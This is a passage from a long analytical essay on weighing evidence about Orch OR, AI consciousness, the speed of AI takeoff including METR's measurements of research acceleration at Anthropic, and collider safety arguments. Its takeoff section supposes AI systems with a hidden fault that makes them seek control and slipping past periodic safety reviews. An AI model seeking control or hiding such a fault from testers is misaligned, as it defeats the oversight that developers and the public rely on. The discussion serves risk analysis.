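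The amount of radiation the equation predicts depends on R₀, the distance over which the calculation spreads each nucleus's mass. The mass has to be spread out because if nuclei were perfect points, E_G would be infinite and every superposition would collapse instantly. The predicted number of events is proportional to 1/R₀³. Penrose had suggested setting R₀ to the natural quantum spread of the nucleus, which in cold germanium is about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres. With the experiment's own conversion factor, this would give roughly 140,000 events, against an excess of only 70. The experiment therefore excluded Diósi's equation for any R₀ below 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, including Penrose's value. The XENONnT dark-matter detector has since raised this limit about eightfold.

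A larger R₀ is a problem for Orch OR because it makes E_G smaller and collapse slower. McQueen reports a 2022 calculation by Derakhshani and colleagues. If R₀ is large enough to agree with the Gran Sasso result, collapse within 25 milliseconds requires a superposition of 4 × 10²³ tubulins in 4 × 10¹⁷ neurons, but a human brain has only about 10¹¹ neurons.

McQueen agrees that this version is refuted but says nobody had ever advocated it. Penrose does not accept Diósi's jostling. He thinks a collapse acts retroactively, so the particle turns out to have been in one place all along and never receives a jolt that would make it radiate. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, largely agree with McQueen about what the data show, although they include Diósi and several people who ran the experiment. They write that it tested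 the lifetime formula only in combination with Diósi's equation.

A direct test would put something relatively heavy into a superposition and see how long the superposition lasts. Donadi and colleagues give the example of a mirror weighing about 10⁻¹² kilograms, whose superposition should collapse within 2 to 13 thousandths of a second. No laboratory can yet isolate such a mirror well enough.

The underground results should lower a credence in Orch OR only to the extent that it rested on Diósi's equation. If a quarter of a 1% credence rested on that equation, losing that quarter would leave about 0.75%. But the results don't rule out Penrose's version partly because it has no equation for calculating the radiation, so it has only half of the worked-out mechanism that would let evidence count against it. Tuszyński, who helped write the reply to Tegmark, now doubts the gravitational collapse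 part of the theory. He and Roeloffs propose that quantum states in microtubules could function without it.

### Anaesthetics, rats and microtubules

Anaesthetics offer a way to test the biology, since they can remove consciousness while leaving much of the body working, though doctors still don't know exactly how. Wiest argues that the many different anaesthetic gases probably share one main target. The strength of a gas closely follows how well it dissolves in olive oil, and half a dose of one gas plus half a dose of another works like a full dose, even when the two have very different effects on the ion channels in nerve membranes. Computer models of anaesthetics binding to tubulin reproduce the relation between strength and solubility. But microtubules can't be the only target, because mice whose receptors for the signalling chemical GABA don't work are somewhat resistant to isoflurane,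 as Wiest accepts.

If anaesthetics work by disturbing microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules should make an animal harder to anaesthetise. Wiest's laboratory tested this with one such drug, epothilone B, which reaches the brain. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave eight male rats isoflurane in repeated sessions, before and after an injection of the drug. They turned each rat on its back and recorded when it could no longer get back on its feet within 30 seconds. The people taking the measurements did not know which injections contained the drug.

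Seven of the eight rats took longer to lose consciousness after the drug, and the average increase across all eight was 69 seconds. The p-value was 0.0016, meaning that a difference this large would be very unlikely if the sessions before and after the injection were interchangeable. The effect size was large by the usual conventions (Cohen's d = 1.9).

But every drug session came after every control session, and rats can become tolerant to isoflurane. Keeping the researchers unaware of the injections does not prevent that. Khan and colleagues also tested four rats without the drug, and these rats too slowed by an average of 69 seconds over about 70 days of repeated sessions.

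Khan and colleagues reply that tolerance could not have built up fast enough in the main experiment. During the control period, the eight rats got slightly quicker, by 1.3 seconds a day. Because the drug sessions were closer together, at one every two days, the researchers also looked at pairs of earlier sessions with that spacing. These showed a slowdown of 2.5 seconds a day, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers treat the total over 16 days, 40 seconds, as the most tolerance could explain. The four untreated rats got quicker between sessions two days apart.

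Tolerance could account for more than the 40 seconds that Khan and colleagues allow for it. After a 41-day break, the untreated rats slowed by 4.5 seconds a day, with sessions every two or three days. Over 16 days that would be 72 seconds, enough to explain the whole effect, although these rats were older and had already been anaesthetised many times. When Khan and colleagues removed eight outlying measurements from the main experiment, the difference was still significant, but its 95% confidence interval was 13 to 43 seconds, almost all of it within the 40-second allowance. A second group of rats on the same schedule, with no drug in any injection, would have shown whether tolerance explained the effect.

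Evidence from other animals makes tolerance a less likely explanation. Ma and Wang report that Li and colleagues broadly replicated the effect in mice in 2025, using different drugs that act on microtubules. A 2015 study of patients by Linganna and colleagues gives weaker support. Khan and colleagues describe it as one of the main reasons for their own experiment. Breast cancer patients who had received taxanes, a class of chemotherapy drugs that stabilise microtubules, had a stronger blood-pressure response to the first cut in surgery and needed more opioid painkillers than other patients. But their heart rates did not differ, and they did not need more anaesthetic. The patients had also received various other drugs, and taxanes mostly don't reach the brain.

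It is therefore fairly plausible that microtubules play some role in anaesthesia, but that role need not involve quantum effects. Microtubules carry supplies to the synapses, and a drug could quieten the brain by interfering with this transport. Khan and colleagues accept that their result may be consistent with classical theories. They argue, however, that isoflurane's known effects on synapses seem to involve other proteins, and that Orch OR, unlike classical theories, predicted a role for microtubules.

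### From rats to a credence

An example with invented numbers shows how much the rat experiment should change someone's credence in Orch OR. Suppose an analyst starts with a 1% credence and gives the result a probability of 0.8 if the theory is true. This figure is less than 1 because a small experiment can miss a real effect. The analyst gives the result a probability of 0.3 if the theory is false, because a classical role for microtubules or tolerance could also produce it. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7, so odds of 1 to 99 become 2.7 to 99 and the credence rises to about 2.6%. An analyst who is more worried about tolerance, and gives the result a probability of 0.6 if the theory is false, ends up at about 1.3%.

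The rat and mouse studies are not independent evidence for a quantum theory, because if microtubules have a classical role in anaesthesia, both species should show it. Multiplying by 2.7 again for the mouse study would therefore put the credence too high, at almost 7%. Suppose Orch OR guarantees that microtubules are involved, and that there is a one in four chance they are involved if the theory is false. Then even proof of their involvement has a likelihood ratio of only 4, and the credence can't rise above about 3.9% however many animals show the effect.

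Giving the theory more weight would require a result that classical theories make unlikely, such as a long-lived superposition of tubulin shapes in a living neuron, or a mirror whose superposition collapsed in the time Penrose predicts. Ma and Wang suggest testing whether anaesthetics suppress quantum signals in microtubules in proportion to their strength in patients, which so far only computer models have shown. Wiest cites brain scans that seemed to detect entanglement in awake volunteers, but Ma and Wang found no independent replication, and the signal might come from the ordinary movement of the brain with each heartbeat. Ma and Wang conclude that no quantum theory of consciousness yet meets all their standards, and they ask for larger studies by independent laboratories that publish their methods and predictions in advance.

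### If the theory is true

If Orch OR is correct, ordinary digital AI is not conscious, no matter how well it talks about its feelings. Quantum collapses may occur in a chip, as they might in any matter, but the program does not orchestrate them. An exact digital simulation of a human brain would lack experience for the same reason.

This conclusion depends on the claim that consciousness arises *only* through such collapses, which Sergi and colleagues describe as the theory's central assumption. No experiment with anaesthetics tests that claim. Microtubules might make animals conscious while some other arrangement could make machines conscious, just as birds fly by flapping and aircraft don't. So an analyst could be nearly sure that quantum states in microtubules produce human consciousness and still give some probability to consciousness in a digital computer.

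Quantum computers, unlike classical ones, rely on orchestrated superpositions. Under Orch OR they would not automatically be conscious, since their designers try to prevent collapse, and the superpositions may displace too little mass for gravity to collapse them before something else does. But the theory does not rule out a conscious machine with the right quantum hardware.

Even if Orch OR were true, the risk of an AI takeover would not change, because the theory by itself, like the claim that machines lack understanding, does not specify any ability that a machine would lack.

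The theory could still affect estimates of whether AI systems can suffer, but less exotic views reach much the same conclusion. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. He says the brain's most basic job is to predict and regulate the state of the body, and emotions and moods are how this regulation feels. He also doubts that what a brain computes can be separated from what it is made of, because a neuron is a living cell that has to keep itself going, whereas a program can move unchanged from one chip to another. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, and Seth sees no good reason to assume that a simulated brain would feel anything. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the current path, though he doesn't rule it out for machines that are much more like living things.

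Seth's reasons for doubting that digital AI could be conscious don't require new physics. An analyst who takes them seriously has already lowered the estimate for digital AI, so adding Orch OR lowers it little further. Suppose the analyst estimates an 8% probability that an AI system is conscious, then gives Orch OR a weight of 5%, taken proportionally from all the other theories. If Orch OR makes digital consciousness impossible, the estimate falls to 0.95 × 8%, or 7.6%, the lowest it can go with that weighting. If the 5% comes instead from biological views that had already ruled out digital consciousness, the estimate doesn't change.

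The effect is even smaller with the credences from the rat example. A 1% credence in Orch OR lowers the 8% to 7.92%, and a 2.6% credence lowers it to 7.79%, so the whole experiment changes the result by about an eighth of a percentage point. Which of the two theories is right matters much more when deciding how to treat quantum hardware. Seth's argument gives no reason to expect experience there, because quantum hardware is no more alive than an ordinary chip, whereas Orch OR does if the machine can sustain the right kind of collapse.

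## The theory that AI ability will jump suddenly

A discontinuous takeoff would raise some estimate of AI risk, unlike the Gödel argument and Orch OR, which would each lower one if they were true. "Takeoff" usually means the period when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People have argued about its speed since the 1960s, for most of that time with almost no data, but AI companies and outside evaluators have published a good deal of data since 2024.

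### From Good to Christiano

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the central idea in 1965. If engineers built a machine that was better than any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) disputes Good's certainty, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or the research might have to wait for something that intelligence alone can't supply.

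Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" for this process, debated it with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that one AI project could go from unremarkable to unstoppable in weeks or even hours, because an AI that rewrote its own code would become better at rewriting it. He pointed out that human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet humans went to the Moon. Hanson replied that progress mostly comes from many small innovations, which spread between firms through trade and copying. Farming and industry each made the economy grow far faster without any single village or factory taking over the world. Hanson still expected rapid change, and in an article that year he suggested that machine intelligence might make the world economy double every week to every month.

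The AI researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for gradual change in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, someone will build one that is slightly worse, and people will already be using it to speed up their work. He answered the point about chimpanzees by saying that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, whereas engineers will be trying to make AI useful at every stage. In his "slow" takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The world economy currently takes about two decades to double.

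These writers disagreed about three separate claims:

- **A break in the trend:** AI ability rises in one step by an amount that would have taken many years at the earlier pace. This is what "discontinuous takeoff" means.
- **Fast growth:** ability rises steeply but without a step, so each system is only somewhat better than the one before, even if the whole rise takes a year or two.
- **A decisive lead:** one company or government gets so far ahead that nobody else can catch up with it or stop it.

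Yudkowsky expected fast growth, a break in the trend, and a decisive lead. Hanson and Christiano both accepted fast growth, but Hanson rejected the decisive lead and Christiano rejected the break. Evidence for one claim therefore doesn't necessarily support the others, although fast growth does make a decisive lead easier to get. If a company is three months behind its rival and progress becomes seven times faster, that gap equals 21 months of progress at the old pace.

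### A model of the feedback

Good's argument has no numbers. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, and later Davidson and Houlden in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), turned it into a model of what happens once AI does all the research on AI software. The model holds the number of chips fixed, so software quality determines how much AI research those chips can do. Doubling the quality is therefore like doubling the number of AI researchers.

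The result depends mainly on r, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research ever done doubles. The calculation goes like this:

1. To double software quality once, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the previous doubling did. This is how the model represents ideas getting harder to find.
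3. After each doubling, the AI researchers work twice as fast.
4. The time for each doubling, compared with the one before, is 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is 1.5, the exponent is −1/3 and each doubling takes 79% as long as the last. If r is 0.7, the exponent is about 0.43 and each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. Small differences in r matter a great deal over several doublings. The following figures illustrate this for a first doubling that takes six months.

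| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 135% | about 27 years |
| 1.0 | 100% | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 89% | about 3.1 years |
| 1.5 | 79% | about 2.2 years |

If r stays above 1, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite period (about two and a half years if r is 1.5). That can't happen, so growth must slow at some point as software approaches the best the chips allow. Davidson and Houlden guess there is a 60% chance that the process would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years' worth into the same time.

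In the model, ability rises along a smooth curve, even when r is well above 1. The model supports fast growth, but anyone who predicts a sudden jump needs a further reason, such as a single insight that makes most earlier methods obsolete.

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. Cunningham and colleagues get about 1 by simply dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They take efficiency and effort to be tripling every year. But the published estimates they list for yearly efficiency gains range from 1.5 times, for small models, to 10 times, for all stages of training together. If research effort triples each year, r would be about 0.4 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end, so the data can't yet show whether progress would accelerate or slow down.

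Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the feedback is strong enough today, while people still do much of the research. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale. With r at 1, progress would keep speeding up on its own only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive.

Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI tools did not clearly speed up engineers. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain, which is about what 16 successive gains of 9% produce. Staff probably overestimate the gain, so the true figure may be below 9%. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each extra point has probably been growing.

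### Whether research can outrun its computers

The most important objection to the model is that thinking is only part of AI research. Researchers also have to test their ideas by training AI models, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If a million AI researchers had to share the same chips, they might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

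A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Suppose that thinking and experiments contribute equally, so that research effort is the product of their square roots. If the supply of experiments is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers increases research effort by a factor of only 2^(1/2), and each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. With r at 1.5, each doubling takes 12% longer than the last, and progress would accelerate only if r were above 2.

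Defenders of the model reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a new training method halves that amount, the same chips can run twice as many tests, and the square root no longer slows the process. This argument holds if small experiments show what will happen in large models, but not if researchers have to test each idea at the size of the newest models, because those keep growing.

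Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily a company can substitute researchers for computing power. In one version of their analysis the two replaced each other quite easily, but in another, which accounted for the growing size of the newest models, they hardly did so at all. The results therefore don't settle the disagreement about experiments.

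Data could be another bottleneck. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using every combination of the public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better recipes. If the same is true of large models, an AI that is brilliant at redesigning models would be working on the smaller source of gains. But it might also be good at producing data, which the experiment could not test.

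### Past jumps and Thorstad's objections

History gives some idea of how often technology breaks its trend. In work published in 2020, the research group AI Impacts examined nearly 40 technological trends and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. It found ten events that clearly produced more than a century of progress at once on at least one measure, and 53 that produced smaller or less certain jumps. The first nuclear weapons, for example, were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per kilogram. A telegraph cable across the Atlantic produced a similar jump in the speed of messages.

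These counts do not mean that a quarter of technologies make jumps equal to a century of progress. The researchers looked for jumps, partly by asking other people for examples, so trends with famous breaks were much more likely to enter the sample. They also tested several measures for some technologies, and a jump in one measure could count even if nobody had cared much about that measure before. The study does establish that large breaks are possible, which makes a credence of practically zero hard to defend. Computer chess, the closest case to AI, gives little support to a break. Ratings of the best programs between 1984 and 2018 contained no jump as large as ten years of progress, although the programs went from weaker than grandmasters to far stronger.

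In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the feedback argument that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this requires growth to keep accelerating for a long time, which is rare, so people who predict it need unusually strong evidence. He argues that they don't have it, because good ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks slow growth, and physical limits eventually stop it. He adds that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear gains in what computers can do.

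Some of these objections are stronger against Good's argument than against Davidson's. The feedback model uses r to account for ideas getting harder to find, and an r above 1 means that the growing workforce more than makes up for this. Physical limits may be too far away to matter for safety. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that effective computing power could grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching those limits if AI also improved and built its own hardware. The objection about bottlenecks depends on the evidence on experiments, which is mixed.

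The point about linear gains is harder to dismiss, because Cunningham and colleagues report the same pattern in current AI. A tenfold increase in training computation adds about 15 points to the capabilities index, for small and large models alike. Whether this prevents an explosion depends on how much each point raises research productivity. Steady gains in points would be enough to keep progress accelerating if each point made research 15% more productive, but not if the increase were only 5%.

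Thorstad's demand for strong evidence applies mainly to the extreme version of the hypothesis, in which AI becomes a thousand times more intelligent than people. A much smaller jump would still matter for risk analysis. If a short burst of acceleration produced three years of progress in one year, anyone trying to test systems before release would have a serious problem.

### What the measurements show

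Public evidence suggests that AI progress has sped up at least once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several curves predicted data they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability. The cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its capabilities index to April 2024. These findings are good evidence for fast growth. They are also mild evidence for breaks, though the jump was tiny next to those in the AI Impacts study. They provide little evidence about feedback, because the AI systems of 2024 did not yet help researchers much.

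The best evidence that AI is now speeding up AI research comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain this. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

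Outsiders can't check that 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different reasonable choices of analysis, and is 1.4 times when the trend includes models from all companies.

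The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a comment thread begun in 2024), which notes that OpenAI's models also roughly doubled their rate of improvement, but in 2024, when nobody credited AI assistants. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025. Perhaps each company got the same one-time boost from training reasoning models on a large scale, and Anthropic got it later. METR partly agrees, as it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the late 2025 acceleration. If nostalgebraist is right about the rest, growth is fast but not self-reinforcing, and the pace should level off.

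Another commenter, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fit a single small jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. But even METR's figure amounts to about one extra year of progress spread over a year, and a discontinuous takeoff would require a jump many times bigger.

Doubling overall progress requires a much larger speedup in researchers' thinking, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both software and growing computing power, so software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. If thinking and experiments matter equally, as in the modified model above, thinking has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas have also become harder to find, which brings Cotra's guess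 to about ten times. Anthropic's employees report a figure of about twelve.

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the same calculation can be read as support for the compute objection, because ten times as much thinking has produced only twice as much progress. Whether the acceleration continues depends on whether something starts to hold the researchers back. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the METR team saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This is some evidence that it will continue, although a bottleneck can be hard to see before a company reaches it.

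OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has never seen, before the later training that teaches it to reason and follow instructions. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyses these data for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

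On a graph this looks like a sharp bend, with OpenAI's line continuing from the same place at a steeper angle. A break in the trend would be a vertical drop between one model and the next. The finding therefore supports fast growth rather than a jump, and only in prediction, which is a poor guide to the pace of ability as a whole. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Ability grew rapidly in that time, as models learned to reason and to work as agents. So a steeper fall in loss need not mean that ability is now growing seven times as fast.

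Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says that two indices of ability show no break to match the one in the loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it leaves out everything models learn from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they practise tasks and get rewarded for success.

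The bend may also have an ordinary cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied all the research from that period to a new model in about March 2026. If so, much of the steep fall is catching up, and it will end once that research has been used. Toby Ord, a philosopher who also worked on argument failure, has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and the company admits that its sample of unseen text was small. The sevenfold figure is therefore weak evidence about feedback, even though the fall in loss is large.

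None of these findings strongly supports a decisive lead. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue that an explosion driven by software alone would probably concentrate power in one company or country, because it doesn't need new factories, whereas one that involved the whole hardware industry would spread it across many. So far, however, the leader has changed. By nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI pulled ahead after its acceleration in 2024, and Anthropic caught up after its own. A lead that disappears after about a year is closer to what Hanson predicted. The evidence could change quickly if a company stopped releasing its best models, because rivals couldn't learn from them and outsiders couldn't see the gap.

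### Who still doubts it

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to imagine that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median researcher gave a 10% probability that machines would be *vastly* better than humans at all tasks within two years of that point. Grace and colleagues described this as possible but improbable. Expecting such a fast rise was therefore a minority view among AI researchers, though most did not treat it as absurd.

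The feedback argument has more support. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked researchers about the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. A little over half thought the argument was at least about as likely as not to be broadly correct. Fast growth is therefore not a fringe idea among AI researchers, at least if it comes after full automation.

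Forecasts for the near future were more cautious. Cunningham and colleagues report a METR study from August 2025 on whether the growth of effective computing power (chips and software efficiency combined) would triple by 2029. The median expert put the probability at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 8% (superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). Superforecasters have underestimated recent AI progress, so analysts should not automatically prefer their lower figure. A median of 20% means that at least half the experts thought the acceleration fairly unlikely, though possibly almost none of them ruled it out.

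People closer to the companies tend to expect more from AI self-improvement. In May 2026 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a 60% probability that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says more cautiously that full self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. The economists and METR staff who wrote about the feedback model with Cunningham don't think the feedback is self-sustaining yet, but two of them said in a note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

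The surveys predate METR's measurements at Anthropic, and opinion has probably moved towards fast growth since. A true break in the trend still has few public defenders outside the writers who have long expected one. An analyst who reads "experts increasingly expect an intelligence explosion" and raises the credence in a sudden jump is treating support for fast growth as support for a break in the trend.

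### How less time raises the risk

Most ways of making AI safer depend on noticing problems while they are still small. Developers test a system, find a fault and correct it in the next one. Governments see harm and pass laws. The time each step takes doesn't depend on how fast AI improves, so systems gain more ability between steps when progress is faster. Cunningham and colleagues list several effects of an acceleration, including less time for technical and social safeguards, slow institutions, and larger gaps in power between companies and between countries.

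METR's work gives an example of the delay. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later. If Anthropic's models had been improving at twice the earlier pace, they would have made almost eight months' progress by the earlier standard before the public learned that the threshold might already have been crossed.

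A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this affects conditional risk. Suppose AI systems have a 10% chance of developing a hidden fault that makes them seek control. At the old pace, the first system powerful enough for the fault to cause a catastrophe would arrive four years after the first system in which testers could notice it. Testers carry out a thorough review every six months, and each review has a 40% chance of finding the fault and getting it fixed.

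| Pace of progress | Reviews before the danger point | Chance that every review misses the fault | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 8 | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| Twice as fast | 4 | 13% | 1.3% |
| Seven times as fast | 1 | 60% | 6% |
| A single jump | 0 | 100% | 10% |

Doubling the pace multiplies the risk by almost eight, because it removes half the chances to catch the fault. Going from the old pace to sevenfold growth adds more risk than going from sevenfold growth to a sudden jump. An analyst could therefore completely reject the idea of a sudden jump and still conclude that takeoff speed is among the most important things to estimate.

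The example leaves out some things that would narrow the gap. AI could speed up the reviews too, and if safety research accelerated as much as the rest, the number of reviews would hardly fall. However, legislation and testing that needs human judgement would be much harder to speed up. People might also put in more effort during a short, frightening period of progress than during a slow one. Finally, the example assumes that the reviews are independent. If the testers keep missing a fault for the same reason, extra years help less and the old pace is riskier than the first row implies.

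A jump also makes earlier safety tests less useful, an effect the table doesn't capture. When growth is fast but continuous, last month's system is still a reasonable guide to this month's, so a company that finds an alarming fault can stop before the next step. After a jump, the existing test results come from a much weaker system than the one now running, and safety arguments of the form "this model is not capable enough to do serious harm" fail without warning. METR could accept Anthropic's conclusion about the July models partly because nobody thought such a jump had just happened.

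A decisive lead changes who could cause the harm. Rivals could no longer check the leader's mistakes, and the people in charge could use the system to seize power even if it did exactly what they asked. But a company with a long lead could also stop and test, which a company with a competitor three weeks behind might feel unable to do. Whether a decisive lead raises the total risk depends on who has it, while shorter warning times raise the risk in nearly every case.

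The 5% median from the 2023 survey does not help much in estimating these conditional risks, because it mixes fast and slow takeoffs in unstated proportions. An analyst would need the same respondents to give their credence in gradual growth, fast growth and a sudden jump, and to estimate the risk under each. With the invented figures above, moving ten percentage points of credence from the old pace to sevenfold growth adds about 0.6 percentage points to the risk, and moving one percentage point from the old pace to a jump adds about 0.1.

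## Particle colliders and the chance that the safety argument is wrong

The lowest risk in the takeoff example was 0.17%. Physicists who assess the safety of particle colliders estimate risks below one in a million, and at that level a mistake in the assessment may be more likely than the disaster. Colliders smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Since 1999 critics have asked whether one could destroy the Earth, which would require physics that most physicists consider very unlikely. The physicists who reviewed the question for the laboratories always answered no, but some of their arguments turned out to be wrong.

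### Strangelets, vacuum decay and black holes

Public concern began with the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start up near New York. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, examined three possible disasters:

- The collider might produce a strangelet, a small lump of matter containing many "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds that make up ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei and convert them until the whole planet was strange matter.
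- Empty space might not be in its lowest-energy state. A violent collision could then tip a small region into a lower state (vacuum decay), and the change would spread through the universe at the speed of light.
- A collision might pack enough energy into a small enough space to form a black hole, which would swallow the matter around it.

The reviewers thought theory was enough to rule out all three. In a RHIC collision, gravity would be about 10²² times too weak to rival the nuclear force, so a black hole could not form. For a strangelet to be dangerous, four unlikely things would all have to be true: strange matter is stable in bulk, very small lumps of it last long enough to do harm, the collider can make them, and they are negatively charged.

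### The cosmic-ray argument

Because theory might be wrong, physicists also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some have far more energy than any collider can supply. They have been hitting planets and stars for billions of years. If such collisions could produce something deadly, they should have done so already.

Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, quantify this for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN runs near Geneva. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth since it formed. About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two main detectors over their planned lifetimes, so the equivalent of the whole experiment has already happened about 100,000 times on the Earth alone. The ratio is even larger for vacuum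 decay, because a collision anywhere in the observable past would have been enough to cause it. Jaffe and colleagues cite an estimate of 10⁴⁷ such collisions, compared with 2 × 10¹¹ planned at RHIC, and conclude that the chance of RHIC triggering vacuum decay is below 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

But when two collider beams meet head-on, whatever they create can end up almost at rest, whereas a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so its products keep moving at close to the speed of light. A strangelet created this way on the Moon might break up before it stopped, and an uncharged black hole could fly straight through the Earth.

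Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, avoided this problem by considering cosmic rays that hit each other in open space, which can leave a strangelet nearly at rest. The gas that forms new stars would sweep it up, and a star turning into strange matter would look like a supernova. Supernovae are rare, so dangerous strangelets must be rarer still, which gave an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the chance of a rapid catastrophe in ten years of running RHIC. But Dar and colleagues admitted that someone could always invent an "ad hoc" hypothesis to defeat such an argument. In one that Jaffe and colleagues describe, a strangelet lasts long enough to cause disaster on Earth but decays in space before it reaches a star.

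In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) asked whether these limits would be reassuring even if correct. The true risk may well be zero, since these are upper limits rather than estimates, but anyone who relies on the limit alone has to be willing to accept a risk that large. A 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing six billion people amounts to 120 expected deaths, and no government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. Kent drew a comparison with British rules on nuclear waste and argued that the risk should be far below 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

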